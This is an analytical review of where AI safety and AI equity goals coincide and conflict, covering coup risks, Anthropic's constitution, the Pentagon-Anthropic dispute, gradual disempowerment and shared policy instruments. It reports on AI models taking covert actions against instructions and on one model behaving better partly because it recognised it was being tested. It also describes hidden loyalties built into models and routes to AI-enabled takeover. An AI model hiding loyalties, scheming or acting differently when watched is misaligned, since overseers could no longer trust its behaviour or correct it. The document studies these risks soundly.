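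Some researchers replied that hardly anyone thinks alignment is automatically good. They expect it to help on average, since almost nothing people could do with an obedient AI would be worse than an AI that nobody controls. This is a good defense of research that companies would otherwise neglect. But customers already pay for models that follow instructions, so companies have a reason to fund work on obedience themselves. A donor who funds more of it may add little protection against an uncontrolled AI while giving operators a better tool.

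### A ruler who needs fewer people

Even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can refuse, resign or talk to a journalist. In mature democracies, soldiers rarely attempt coups, partly because each expects the others to stay loyal to the constitution. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research group Forethought, argues that sufficiently advanced AI would remove this check, because a leader trying to take over a state could replace these people with AI systems loyal to one person.

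Ordinary reluctance can stop an illegal order that needs many people's cooperation. If the order needs 20 officials, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of refusing, the chance that all of them comply is 0.9^20, or about 12 percent. If AI does most of the work and only two officials are needed, the chance rises to 81 percent. Real officials influence one another, so their choices are not independent. Copies of one model are an extreme case, because they share the same training and will tend to refuse or comply together, and whoever can retrain the model can change how every copy responds.

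Forethought is most worried about heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies. In one scenario, an army replaces soldiers with robots during a crisis and trains the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without saying which comes first. A company executive could also give a model a secret loyalty and have each generation of models build it into the next, until an army was using them. Or a few people could keep the best systems for hacking, weapons design and political strategy to themselves.

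The danger exists even if alignment succeeds, because a developer could align a model perfectly to one person. It requires AI that surpasses top human experts in these fields, and the first two scenarios also require governments or armies to deploy it widely. Obedient systems could help a ruler watch and censor opponents long before any coup. People might also lose influence slowly without anyone planning it, which some researchers call gradual disempowerment.

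Forethought asks developers to write rules against helping with coups into their models' principles and their government contracts. Outside auditors should search for hidden loyalties, with access to the training data and the model's internals. A company's security should hold even against its own chief executive. Governments should buy military AI from several providers and make sure no one person controls enough of it to stage a coup. AI companies should tell legislators from all major parties what their systems can do.

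Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards. It answers that removing some would require other people's consent, and that a leader may never try to seize power if no clear opportunity arises. Preventing coups can also conflict with other safety aims. Giving everyone a system that designs weapons would make a coup harder but would help terrorists, so Forethought wants several public bodies to oversee such systems. It opposes merging AI development into a single project unless that is necessary to reduce other risks, a position close to Toner's on central control.

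Two of the study's authors did most of the research while working at Open Philanthropy, which counts against the idea that the field's main funder keeps it from examining power. However, the study's remedies mostly divide control over AI without redistributing its profits.

### Principles written by a company or by the public

Anthropic has adopted the first of these safeguards. In January 2026 it published a new constitution for Claude, a statement of values that it uses in training. Anthropic writes that people who seized power illegitimately have always needed many others to cooperate. It wants Claude to refuse such cooperation, as a soldier or an official might, even if the request comes from Anthropic.

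Claude should judge whether a use of power is legitimate by considering whether someone is gaining power through a fair process or through fraud and coercion, whether courts, elections and the press can still check that power, and whether the person is acting openly. The constitution treats surveillance of dissidents and journalists as an illegitimate use of power. It also forbids Claude from ever helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society.

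These rules have two large gaps. First, the constitution covers only the Claude models that Anthropic offers for general use, and the company also trains specialised ones. Second, Claude may refuse an order from Anthropic, but it must not lie, sabotage work or resist retraining. This restriction makes sense for safety, because a model with mistaken values should not be able to prevent its own correction. But it also means that Anthropic leaders trying to seize power could retrain a model that refused to help, so the company's staff and outside law would have to stop them.

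Anthropic has also tried letting the public write the principles. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to ask about 1,000 Americans how an AI system should behave. Participants proposed rules and cast more than 38,000 votes on one another's proposals. Researchers turned the most widely supported rules into a constitution and trained a small model on it. About half of the ideas in the public constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution at the time. The public put more weight on impartiality and on access for disabled people.

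The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias than one trained on Anthropic's principles, on a test covering nine social categories, and did about as well at language and mathematics. That weakens the objection that public involvement must make models worse. Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on disability rights, to the constitution it used for its commercial models. OpenAI ran a similar consultation in 2025, surveying more than 1,000 people in different countries, and changed some of its rules for model behaviour.

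In both cases the company chose the participants and the method, and it could ignore the result. Neither consultation included most of the people AI affects, and the 2023 experiment included nobody outside the United States. A consultation can improve a company's principles, but the company keeps the right to decide.

### What a safety label sells

Customers will not pay much for a model that ignores their instructions, so alignment makes AI easier to sell. In his talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*, the machine learning researcher David Krueger calls the risk this creates "the ditch of danger". Nobody wants to deploy a badly aligned system, but a somewhat better aligned one becomes useful, and therefore profitable, while people still don't understand how it works or have good reason to trust it.

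Krueger imagines a system that would earn its owner a billion dollars but has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, which amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. The owner would collect the whole billion and bear almost none of the expected loss, so partial success at alignment could make a reckless release more attractive.

Other critics say that the word "safe" can make a harmful product seem respectable. In *AI Safety*, Deepak P. (2024) gives the example of a job applicant whom an AI system rejects for reasons linked to race or gender. The software works as its makers intended and no one has hacked it, so it could pass as safe under a narrow definition. Without an explanation of the decision, the applicant cannot prove what happened.

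Deepak P., a computer scientist at Queen's University Belfast, distinguishes three things a company could disclose: its code and training data, the goals it gave the system, and the reasons for each decision. He found that the safety debate of late 2023 barely addressed any of them. President Biden's executive order required developers to share safety results with the government, which would not have helped an applicant affected by an AI system's decision. He fears that racist policing software or a pay system that squeezes gig workers could be labelled "safe AI".

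His account of the omission is convincing, but his evidence that the safety debate changed the law is weak. He compares the 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act, which mostly referred to the safety of people, with a 2023 press release that referred to safe AI, but a press release is poor evidence of what a law does. The final act gives people a right to an explanation of some important decisions made with high-risk AI systems, which is close to what he asks for. He also gives no case in which a safety label protected a harmful system from a lawsuit or a ban.

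In an opinion piece published by AlgoSoc, Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology calls "safe frontier model" an oxymoron. He argues that the history of safety engineering shows more reliable software is not necessarily safer, because harm arises from how the software interacts with people and other systems. In his view, methods that try to program safety into the model provide only a "safety veneer". His argument applies well to AI used in a welfare office or a hospital, but less well to a model that could explain how to make a pathogen, because a refusal in the model itself can prevent harm wherever people use it.

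A developer can also pass off ordinary commercial progress as progress in safety, which is known as safetywashing. In 2024 Richard Ren and colleagues, many of them at the Center for AI Safety, tried to measure how easily the field's own tests allowed this. For each of dozens of models, they combined results on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single score for general capability, then checked how closely safety test results correlated with that score.

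Scores on popular tests of truthfulness and moral knowledge had a correlation of about 0.8 with general capability, so a company could improve its safety results on these tests just by building a more capable model. Bias was much less correlated with capability, and more capable models scored as more dangerous on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons. Ren and colleagues wanted researchers to report these correlations and focus on problems that greater capability would not solve.

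Those models are now obsolete, and the figures describe the tests of their time. Later work found a different weakness. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 model to stop taking covert actions against its instructions. In their tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the model also became more likely to remark in its reasoning that someone was testing it, which probably explains part of the improvement. A buyer who sees only the 0.4 percent figure would overestimate how well the model behaves in ordinary use.

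### Safety institutes turn to security

Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023. Deepak P. quoted the British institute's founding paper, which warned that AI could "concentrate unaccountable power into the hands of a few", but he saw hardly any practical plan for dealing with that risk.

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. That June the US Commerce Department renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to test for threats to national security, assess foreign adversaries' AI systems, and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments.

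The British institute still does safety work, such as testing whether models misbehave without being told to. Its new name mattered more for AI ethics, because it confirmed that discrimination was outside the institute's focus. The American change went further, because an agency that opposes other countries' AI rules serves its own state and that state's companies, even if its tests for biological risk are excellent. Both institutes began with aims broad enough to include the public's interests, but no law prevented a new government from narrowing those aims.

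### Anthropic's two refusals

The clearest conflict between a safety commitment and a state began with contracts that the Pentagon signed in July 2025 with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, each worth up to $200 million. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of records that The Intercept obtained by suing the government. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting", and all four contracts provided for a two-way exchange of information.

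Anthropic loosened its usual terms for this work but kept bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 the Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Hegseth met Dario Amodei on February 24 and gave him three days to accept. Amodei refused on February 26.

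The refusal was narrow. Amodei supported AI for lawful foreign intelligence in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), and said that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence. He objected to them because current models were too unreliable, but he objected to mass domestic surveillance on principle. American agencies can legally buy detailed records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a picture of anyone's life. Refusing to support domestic surveillance does not protect a Kenyan or a German whose data the same agencies collect.

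The Pentagon said it had no intention of conducting mass surveillance or taking people out of targeting decisions. Fortune (2026) noted that the dispute might depend on how each side defined "surveillance" and "autonomous". An Anthropic spokesperson told the magazine that the Pentagon's compromise wording would have allowed officials to disregard the safeguards at will. If the Pentagon had no such plans, the limits would have had little effect on it, apart from the precedent of a supplier setting terms.

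President Trump then ordered all federal agencies to stop using Claude, and Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. The label also barred military contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon, according to Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The United States had previously reserved the label for foreign adversaries and companies linked to them. Fortune's *Judge: Pentagon punished Anthropic for 'arrogance,' and that's illegal* (2026) reports that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the punishment.

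The Washington Times (2026) reported that the military was already using Anthropic's Claude models against Iran on the day the label became public. Claude reportedly ran inside Maven, a system from the data company Palantir that helps officers analyse intelligence and choose targets. Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, while Palantir said there was no evidence that its software was at fault.

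Amodei said in June that a person makes the final decision in such strikes, and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in this one. Neither of Anthropic's bans covered targeting that a human approves. A company can't enforce a promise about such uses if it cannot find out how its model contributed to a strike.

Anthropic sued, and two courts reached opposite results under different laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California found that the government had punished Anthropic for its "arrogance" in criticising the administration and had no real basis for fearing sabotage. In *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, Guariglia (2026) welcomed the decision but noted that Lin protected Anthropic's right to criticise the government without deciding whether a company's choices about how customers may use its technology are themselves protected speech.

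A month later a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes the majority's finding that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block functions the department considered authorised. The judges treated the developer's control over its model as a possible security risk. If this reasoning stands, a company that trains its models to refuse illegitimate orders may give the government a legal reason to stop buying from it. Anthropic asked for another hearing in October, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to one.

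Meanwhile the Pentagon turned to other suppliers, and by September it had moved about 90 percent of its classified work off Claude, including everything on Maven (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Emil Michael, the official in charge, said that soldiers preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT and found xAI's Grok faster. He also said it had been a mistake to rely on a single model. Forethought also wants armies to buy from several providers, so that no company can build a hidden loyalty into all their systems. In this case, having several providers let the Pentagon replace the one that refused.

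Anthropic's commitment therefore restrained its own product more than it restrained the state. Still, it forced a public argument about surveillance that would otherwise have been settled privately through the contracts. It remains unclear how restricted the replacement models are, because many of the records are heavily redacted and, when Biddle wrote, the government had released only OpenAI's contract for classified networks.

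Rosen argues in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* that the problem lies outside both parties. Congress could ban agencies from buying Americans' records in bulk, and the ban would bind the Pentagon whichever AI model it used. Until then, the limit depends on every capable supplier refusing such work, and each could win a large contract by accepting it.

### Washington's control over releases

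In June 2026 the government also gained leverage over unreleased models. An executive order called for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that this amounts to licensing in practice.

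Safety advocates have long wanted officials to test powerful models before release and to be able to stop the dangerous ones. Anthropic itself has asked for governments to have that power. The US government now has much of it, and companies can no longer decide alone when to release a model. For 19 days, Anthropic could not sell its best models while its rivals could sell theirs. This is strong evidence against the claim that safety policy always protects developers.

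However, the gain went to the executive branch, and the public gained little. By November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether officials apply the same standard to every company. Anthropic was in court against the Pentagon when the Commerce Department acted. The timing doesn't prove retaliation, since the models may have posed a real danger, but the secrecy makes it hard to tell which explanation is right. A law could let officials keep the power to stop a release but require them to publish their reasons and defend them before a judge.

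## Where the goals of safety and equity coincide and where they conflict

A law that made officials defend a blocked release before a judge would appeal to two groups. People who fear a catastrophe would keep a way to stop dangerous models, and people who fear the abuse of power could see how officials used it. Some researchers think the two groups' interests coincide like this most of the time. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

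1. AI's everyday harms and the risk of a catastrophe both arise because developers race one another and answer to nobody outside.
2. The same instruments, such as audits and legal liability, restrain these developers whichever harm they might cause.
3. Each side therefore advances its own aims by supporting the other.

The first premise fits a chatbot that a company rushes out with poor safeguards and poor tests for bias, but it fits other cases badly. A bank that builds its own biased credit-scoring software isn't racing anyone, and a careful public laboratory with no competitors could still lose control of an advanced system if nobody knows how to align one. The second premise could hold even if the first is wrong, just as a seat belt protects passengers whatever caused the crash.

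Even together, the premises don't fully support the conclusion. They give each side a reason to back the shared instruments, but no reason to back the rest of the other side's programme.

### From a truce to a common opponent

Early versions of the argument were modest. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called the camps "presentists" and "futurists" and proposed dividing people instead into "societalists," who want AI to benefit society, whether its effects come soon or late, and "intellectualists," who pursue it for its scientific interest. Societalists from both camps could study how to make any AI more beneficial, support policies that cover all AI, and persuade colleagues to care about its consequences. Baum advised them to talk mostly about existing AI because researchers and officials were more interested in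 it.

People who oppose racial bias in prison sentencing appeal to the equal worth of every person. Some futurists apply the same principle to everyone who may ever live, and conclude that biased sentencing matters little compared with anything that could change the course of civilisation.

*Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2019) describes how people focused on near-term concerns and people focused on long-term ones could benefit from each other's work. Policies and partnerships that begin with today's problems could affect how societies handle far more powerful systems. People working on today's problems could use the forecasts and contingency plans of those focused on the long term.

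Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) argued in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" mix up four questions: how advanced the AI is, how far ahead its effects lie, how certain they are and how extreme. Existing software, for example, could entrench inequality for generations, so a near-term technology can have long-term effects. Separating the questions also clarifies what people disagree about. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni answered Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI with a survey in which experts did not expect it soon, but Bostrom's argument did not depend on its coming soon. They disagreed mainly about whether anyone should work on the danger now.

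*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) borrows from constitutional law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people accept a rule without agreeing on the reasons for it. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights came about this way. The paper suggests four areas where both camps could agree on policy: how to publish research that others might misuse, military AI, disinformation, and protection from systems that covertly steer people's behaviour.

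One argument for cooperation between the AI safety and equity camps rests on the assumption that policymakers listen more to a united community. Scientists who opposed missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s agreed on concrete goals and helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting them. Biologists who feared that gene splicing could create new diseases met in 1975 to set shared standards, and their open discussion helped inform policymakers. Nanotechnology researchers quarrelled in public in the early 2000s and, according to this argument, lost a chance to influence policy as a result. Three hand-picked cases are thin evidence, and the missile scientists had an agreement on goals that the AI camps lack.

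Stix and Maas acknowledged that such agreements have weaknesses. One can collapse when circumstances change, because nobody has worked out its limits. It can also cut short a debate that would have led both sides to a better policy. And it may be too vague to act on, as when everyone endorses "responsible AI development" without having to do anything.

Some campaigners make the much stronger claim that discrimination, surveillance and extinction are all examples of one problem, the concentration of power in and through AI. On this view, it hardly matters politically whether today's models are crude text predictors or forerunners of superintelligence, because a few unaccountable companies impose the risk either way. They propose a broad coalition to restrict what those companies may build.

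This claim treats racing and concentrated power as parts of one problem, but reducing one can make the other worse. If a court split a dominant developer into four companies, power would be less concentrated, but the race would have three more competitors. This is why some safety researchers have preferred a small number of projects. Misuse doesn't fit the claim well either, since a terrorist who makes a weapon with a freely available model has benefited from the spread of power. The effect of halting research also depends on the technology, since a halt would give up useful products without preventing an extinction if superintelligence were impossible.

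### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) presents a theory that connects safety and equity more closely than a common opponent does. In this theory, people could permanently lose control of their societies even if no AI system rebels or suddenly becomes much more capable.

Economies and states serve people because people vote, go on strike and choose what to buy, and, less visibly, because institutions depend on them. Pay for work accounts for about 60 percent of American economic output, and consumer spending for about 70 percent. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, any of whom can refuse to cooperate.

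If AI does this work better and more cheaply, companies that keep human staff lose business to those that don't. Wages shrink, so people have less influence as customers. A government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. These companies also spend part of their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it harder for voters to slow the process.

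Kulveit and colleagues compare a government that AI has made less dependent on workers' taxes to states that are funded by oil revenue and can ignore their citizens. Suppose a government collects $100 billion a year, $80 billion from workers and $20 billion from companies. A general strike that cut workers' taxes by a quarter would cost it $20 billion. If AI reversed the two shares, the same strike would cost $5 billion.

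In this future, people might stay rich but have little say, or they might be unable to afford land and energy that AI systems use more profitably. Either could happen even if AI were perfectly obedient and gave each company and ministry exactly what it asked for. Under this theory, workers' bargaining power, usually an equity concern, is therefore also a safeguard against existential catastrophe.

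The weakest step in the argument is the claim that people who lose their economic value will also lose political power. *How to Count AIs* (2026) counters that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, and that governments can tax AI and support those who lose their jobs. Pensioners do little paid work and still have considerable political influence. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Neither case fully answers the argument, since pensioners have working relatives and Norway still taxes its citizens heavily, but both show that rights can outlast the economic conditions that helped create them.

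Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes the broader criticism that the theory includes only feedback that makes matters worse. He argues that people notice what is happening to them, form movements and fight back, and he expects serious social conflict well before AI takes over most work. The American votes against data centres in November 2026 support his view. He also argues that the expectation of very powerful AI could itself cause upheaval. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they think companies would use their wealth to weaken it. Jedlička shows that a quiet decline is unlikely, but he does not show that the resistance would win.

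How much a strike can achieve could depend on when it happens. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models an economy in which companies may shed workers slowly at first, and unemployment then jumps once companies run entirely by AI can produce more cheaply than those that employ people. The model shows that this pattern is possible but does not predict when it would occur. If it did occur, the slow phase might not alarm enough people, and a strike would have lost most of its force by the time of the jump.

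*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests that workers will compete with people assisted by AI before they compete with AI alone. If so, the first to lose out would be people without good AI tools, and the problem would look like ordinary inequality. Wider access to those tools would help at that stage, but it would help much less once employers no longer needed people.

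Dependence on AI is also different from disempowerment. People already rely on pilots and power stations without losing control of their society. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reserves the term "permanent disempowerment" for cases in which people have lost their influence and cannot realistically regain it. By this definition, a city that lets AI run its welfare office is still in control if it can change the rules, overturn decisions and hire people to do the work again. It risks losing that control once it has dismissed everyone who knows how to do the work.

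Kulveit and colleagues call institutions "aligned" if they broadly give people what they want, and say explicitly that they are not judging whether these institutions are just. Critics who care about equity also object that a country could prevent gradual disempowerment by keeping its present workers, voters and officials in charge, and still exclude everyone it excludes now.

### Small harms that accumulate

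Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, starts from present harms, whereas most writing on existential risk focuses on a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a superintelligence seizing control. In her "accumulative" hypothesis, smaller disruptions such as manipulation, cyberattacks, mass surveillance, economic instability and rights violations wear down a society's ability to recover, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

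Suppose a society can survive any shock smaller than 10 on some scale, and six separate AI harms each lower that limit by 1. The society could once have survived a financial panic of size 5, but the panic now exceeds its limit of 4. Neither the panic nor any one of the six harms would look like an existential risk on its own.

If Kasirzadeh is right, much of AI ethics is also work on existential risk, and the two camps have been studying different stages of the same process. But she still has to show that the harms add up. Jedlička objects that her theory, like that of gradual disempowerment, leaves out the feedback that would slow the decline. If each scandal led to a reform that restored the lost point, the society in the example would never get weaker. Kasirzadeh says that finding the critical thresholds would take historical evidence, expert judgement and constant monitoring, but she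 doesn't attempt to set any, so a government can't use the theory to tell how close it is to danger.

The accumulative hypothesis could also lead safety researchers to rank present harms in a way that equity advocates would reject. Software that denies jobs to 10,000 disabled people does them a serious injustice but may hardly weaken society. A disinformation campaign that makes millions of voters distrust an election would rank much higher. Anyone who cared about discrimination only because it could contribute to collapse would neglect the applicants. The hypothesis gives safety researchers an extra reason to work on some present harms, but it can't replace the ordinary reason, which is that the victims deserve better.

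### How separate the two fields are

If the overlap is as large as its advocates think, we might expect safety and ethics researchers to work together often. Roytburg and Miller (2025) checked this in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* by searching the proceedings of twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025 for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then using a language model to remove irrelevant papers. Of the remaining 6,442 papers, 2,874 used only safety terms, 2,959 only ethics terms, and 609 both.

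They then mapped co-authorship among authors with more than one paper and found that 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one field. They could connect 16.9 percent of pairs of safety and ethics authors through a chain of co-authors within five steps, compared with the 21.5 percent they would expect if the labels "safety" and "ethics" were assigned at random across the same network.

The paper's most quoted result is weaker. According to the abstract, 5 percent of papers account for more than 85 percent of the links between the fields. The detailed results instead measure authors, and show that the best-connected 5 percent lie on 88.1 percent of the shortest routes between safety and ethics researchers. Randomly shuffling the safety and ethics labels only lowers that figure to 86.4 percent. Well-connected people dominate most co-author networks, so this concentration is little evidence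 of a split between safety and ethics.

The two fields also share more people than the headline suggests. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51 percent had used terms from both fields. That may overstate the overlap, because a single term from the other field is enough to classify an author as "mixed". The 83.1 percent is also higher than the figure for either field (73.5 percent for safety and 68.2 percent for ethics), probably because of how the calculation treats mixed authors. The study is good evidence that researchers prefer to collaborate within their own field, but not that only a handful of people connect the two fields.

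In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared the problems studied in 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with those in 1,780 safety papers, most of which they gathered from 35 organisations and from individual researchers. One of the two read every title and abstract and labelled the risks and remedies in each.

AI safety and AI ethics researchers both study how to explain a model's behaviour, what data went into it, unreliable benchmarks, malicious use and weak governance. Other problems belong almost entirely to one field. Ethics papers cover software that manages workers, data collected without consent, and automated decisions that people cannot appeal. Safety papers cover attackers who tamper with the reward signal an AI system learns from, systems that improve themselves, and models that misreport their reasoning. Ethics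 researchers often involve the people a system affects, but safety researchers rarely do.

Safety and ethics researchers both want AI systems to be explainable, but for different reasons. Safety researchers want to stop a system from failing, while ethics researchers want someone to be able to hold its owner responsible afterwards. A map of the circuits inside a model may help an engineer find a hidden goal, but it won't help a rejected rental applicant work out what to write in an appeal.

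Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that safety abstracts have become more similar to ethics abstracts. They warn that this may be partly because AI writing tools make all papers sound alike.

One study distinguishes four ways for the safety and equity camps to deal with each other: trying to discredit the other side, ignoring it, sharing conferences without really talking, or "critical bridging", which means working on shared problems while being open about disagreements. The study favors bridging, but it leaves out conflicts where one side can gain only at the other's expense, and it doesn't consider the influence of funding and lobbying. It also concedes that confrontation may be more useful when a compromise would water down regulation. It therefore shows that the camps have plenty to cooperate on, but it can't show how often cooperation is the better strategy.

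### Five instruments that could serve both aims

Bristow and colleagues find that both camps support many of the same policies. The table lists five that could advance both safety and equity, and what each can miss if a legislature writes it with only one of those aims in mind.

| Instrument | Value for safety | Value for equity | What a narrow version misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Outsiders can check a developer's tests for dangerous abilities | People can find out how a system reached a decision about them | Individual decisions, if only safety reports are public |
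| Audits | Independent testers look for misuse and loss of control | Independent testers compare errors between groups | Any harm outside the auditor's instructions |
| Incident reporting | Near misses warn of larger failures | Many small complaints reveal a pattern | Harms below the reporting threshold |
| Whistleblower protection | Staff can reveal dangers their employer hides | Workers can reveal bias and mistreatment | Contractors, if only employees qualify |
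| Liability | Developers pay for accidents they cause | Injured people receive compensation | Harms too large to pay for or too small to sue over |

Transparency serves both safety and equity only if the law requires the information each needs. A regulator worried about catastrophe wants to know what a model can do and how the developer tested it. A person whose benefits were stopped by an automated system wants to know which facts about her it used and whom she can ask to correct them. A developer could publish hundreds of pages on its model's biological weapons risks without helping her. Records of where the training data came from are more useful for both goals. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that safety researchers use them to study what a model has memorised, while ethics researchers use them to trace abusive or stolen material.

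Joint audits can save money. Suppose it costs $300,000 to give an auditor secure access to a model and $200,000 to run each set of tests. Separate audits for dangerous abilities and for discrimination would cost $1 million, while a joint audit, which needs access only once, would cost $700,000. Roytburg and Miller want shared benchmarks that would require a model both to resist attempts to break its safeguards and to treat groups fairly. Such a benchmark should report the two results separately, because a model that scores 95 for security and 45 for fairness averages 70, which might look like a pass.

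Incident reports help equity mainly by combining many small cases. An employer that considers 100 qualified applicants from each of two groups might wrongly reject two from one group and one from the other, which could easily be chance. If 500 employers use the same software with the same results, the totals are 1,000 and 500, and chance is no longer a plausible explanation. Safety researchers value reports of near misses for a similar reason, since one odd failure may be the first sign of a common fault. But a reporting rule that covers only potential catastrophes would exclude the hiring cases. Developers might not know about those cases, so the public would need a way to report them directly.

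Whistleblower protection can advance equity as much as safety. Employees often learn of a danger before any regulator does, and Daniel Kokotajlo's case showed that they can risk a fortune by keeping their freedom to speak. People who label data or review disturbing material can describe working conditions that no test of a model would reveal. Many of them work for contractors in other countries, so a law that protects only a developer's own employees would cover an engineer who reports a hidden danger but not a data worker who reports withheld pay.

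Liability works best for medium-sized harms. Suppose an AI system has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, and the company that runs it is worth $50 billion. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company can lose only what it has, so its expected loss is $500 million. The threat of lawsuits would justify spending only a twentieth as much on prevention as the danger to others warrants. Liability would not deter a company from risking extinction, because nobody would be left to sue. Fines for unsafe conduct would help, because they apply before any disaster.

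Companies can also escape liability for small harms. If biased software costs each of 1,000 people $5,000 in wages and a lawsuit costs $20,000, nobody will sue alone, though a group claim could solve that. Even when people do sue, courts in many countries base compensation partly on lost earnings, so injuring a poor person costs a company less than injuring a rich one. Stricter liability would make developers more careful, but a legislature that also wanted equity would have to change how courts calculate damages.

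### Delay and early access

Safety advocates often ask developers to wait, which also delays the benefits of new technology. Suppose a new medical model would save 1,000 lives a month in countries with few doctors. If extra testing delayed it by six months, 6,000 people would die whom the model could have saved. If the tests reduced the chance of human extinction by one in a million, they would save 8,000 of today's eight billion people in expectation, more than the delay would kill, but a reduction of one in two million would save only 4,000. The right decision depends on the size of this reduction, which nobody can estimate to within a factor of two.

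The totals also don't show that the patients who die during the delay live in poor countries, while everyone shares the benefit of caution. A government that imposed the delay for the world's sake could at least pay for those countries to use older models that have already passed their tests. This would remove much of the conflict wherever an older model is nearly as good.

Even if a technology is released early, the patients in the example might still wait years for it, because companies normally sell first to customers who can pay. An argument against delay that cites the needs of the poor is much more convincing when it includes a plan to get the technology to them.

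### Secrecy and public scrutiny

Safety sometimes requires secrecy. It is dangerous to publish a test that shows exactly how a model helps someone make a pathogen, and developers have to guard a frontier model's weights against theft. But people who want to challenge a company or a government need evidence they can see.

A developer can often separate the two kinds of information, for example by withholding the steps for making a weapon while publishing how often its model misjudges applicants from each ethnic group. But the organisation with the secrets usually decides what is too dangerous to reveal, and it can also claim danger to hide facts that are only embarrassing. An independent body with access to everything could rule on each claim. That would limit the abuse, but the public would have to trust the inspectors, and communities with bad experience of the police or the welfare office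 may have little reason to. Including some representatives of these communities on the body would do more to earn their trust than further assurances from officials.

Stix and Maas listed rules for publishing risky research as one promising area for agreement, because both camps worry about misuse. The two camps may agree that some results should stay private but still disagree about who decides.

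### Scarce money

Bristow and colleagues report that the safety and ethics camps disagree about whether funding one must take money from the other. The answer depends on the donor. Baum pointed out that for people who prioritize the far future, advanced AI competes with nuclear war and climate change, and hardly at all with today's AI problems. If such a donor stopped funding AI safety, the money would probably go to preventing pandemics, so the donor's safety grants take little from ethics groups.

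The two goals conflict when a public agency has a fixed budget for AI. If it has 100 testers and assigns 90 of them to weapons and cyberattacks, only 10 remain for discrimination, surveillance and everything else. The British institute made this kind of choice in 2025 when it decided not to focus on bias. Joint audits would let the same staff test for more harms, but the agency would still have to decide which to prioritize.

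### Control without justice, and justice without control

Roytburg and Miller argue that no system is truly safe unless it is also just, and that justice requires a system to be robust and controllable. The first claim is true only if "safe" already includes justice. A system can be safe in the narrower sense of preventing misuse and loss of control and still be unjust. The welfare office's model refused every dangerous request, but claimants could still lose their income with no right of appeal, and more research on obedience would not give them one.

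An AI developer could also be equitable but unsafe. If every adult on Earth owned an equal share of it and elected its board, the board might consult widely, pay its data workers well and divide its profits equally. But if its engineers did not know how to align a superintelligence, they could lose control of it just as a private company's engineers could. Fair ownership would not teach them how. It might make the developer more cautious, because the people at risk would have a vote, but the owners might also vote to go faster if they wanted the benefits badly enough.

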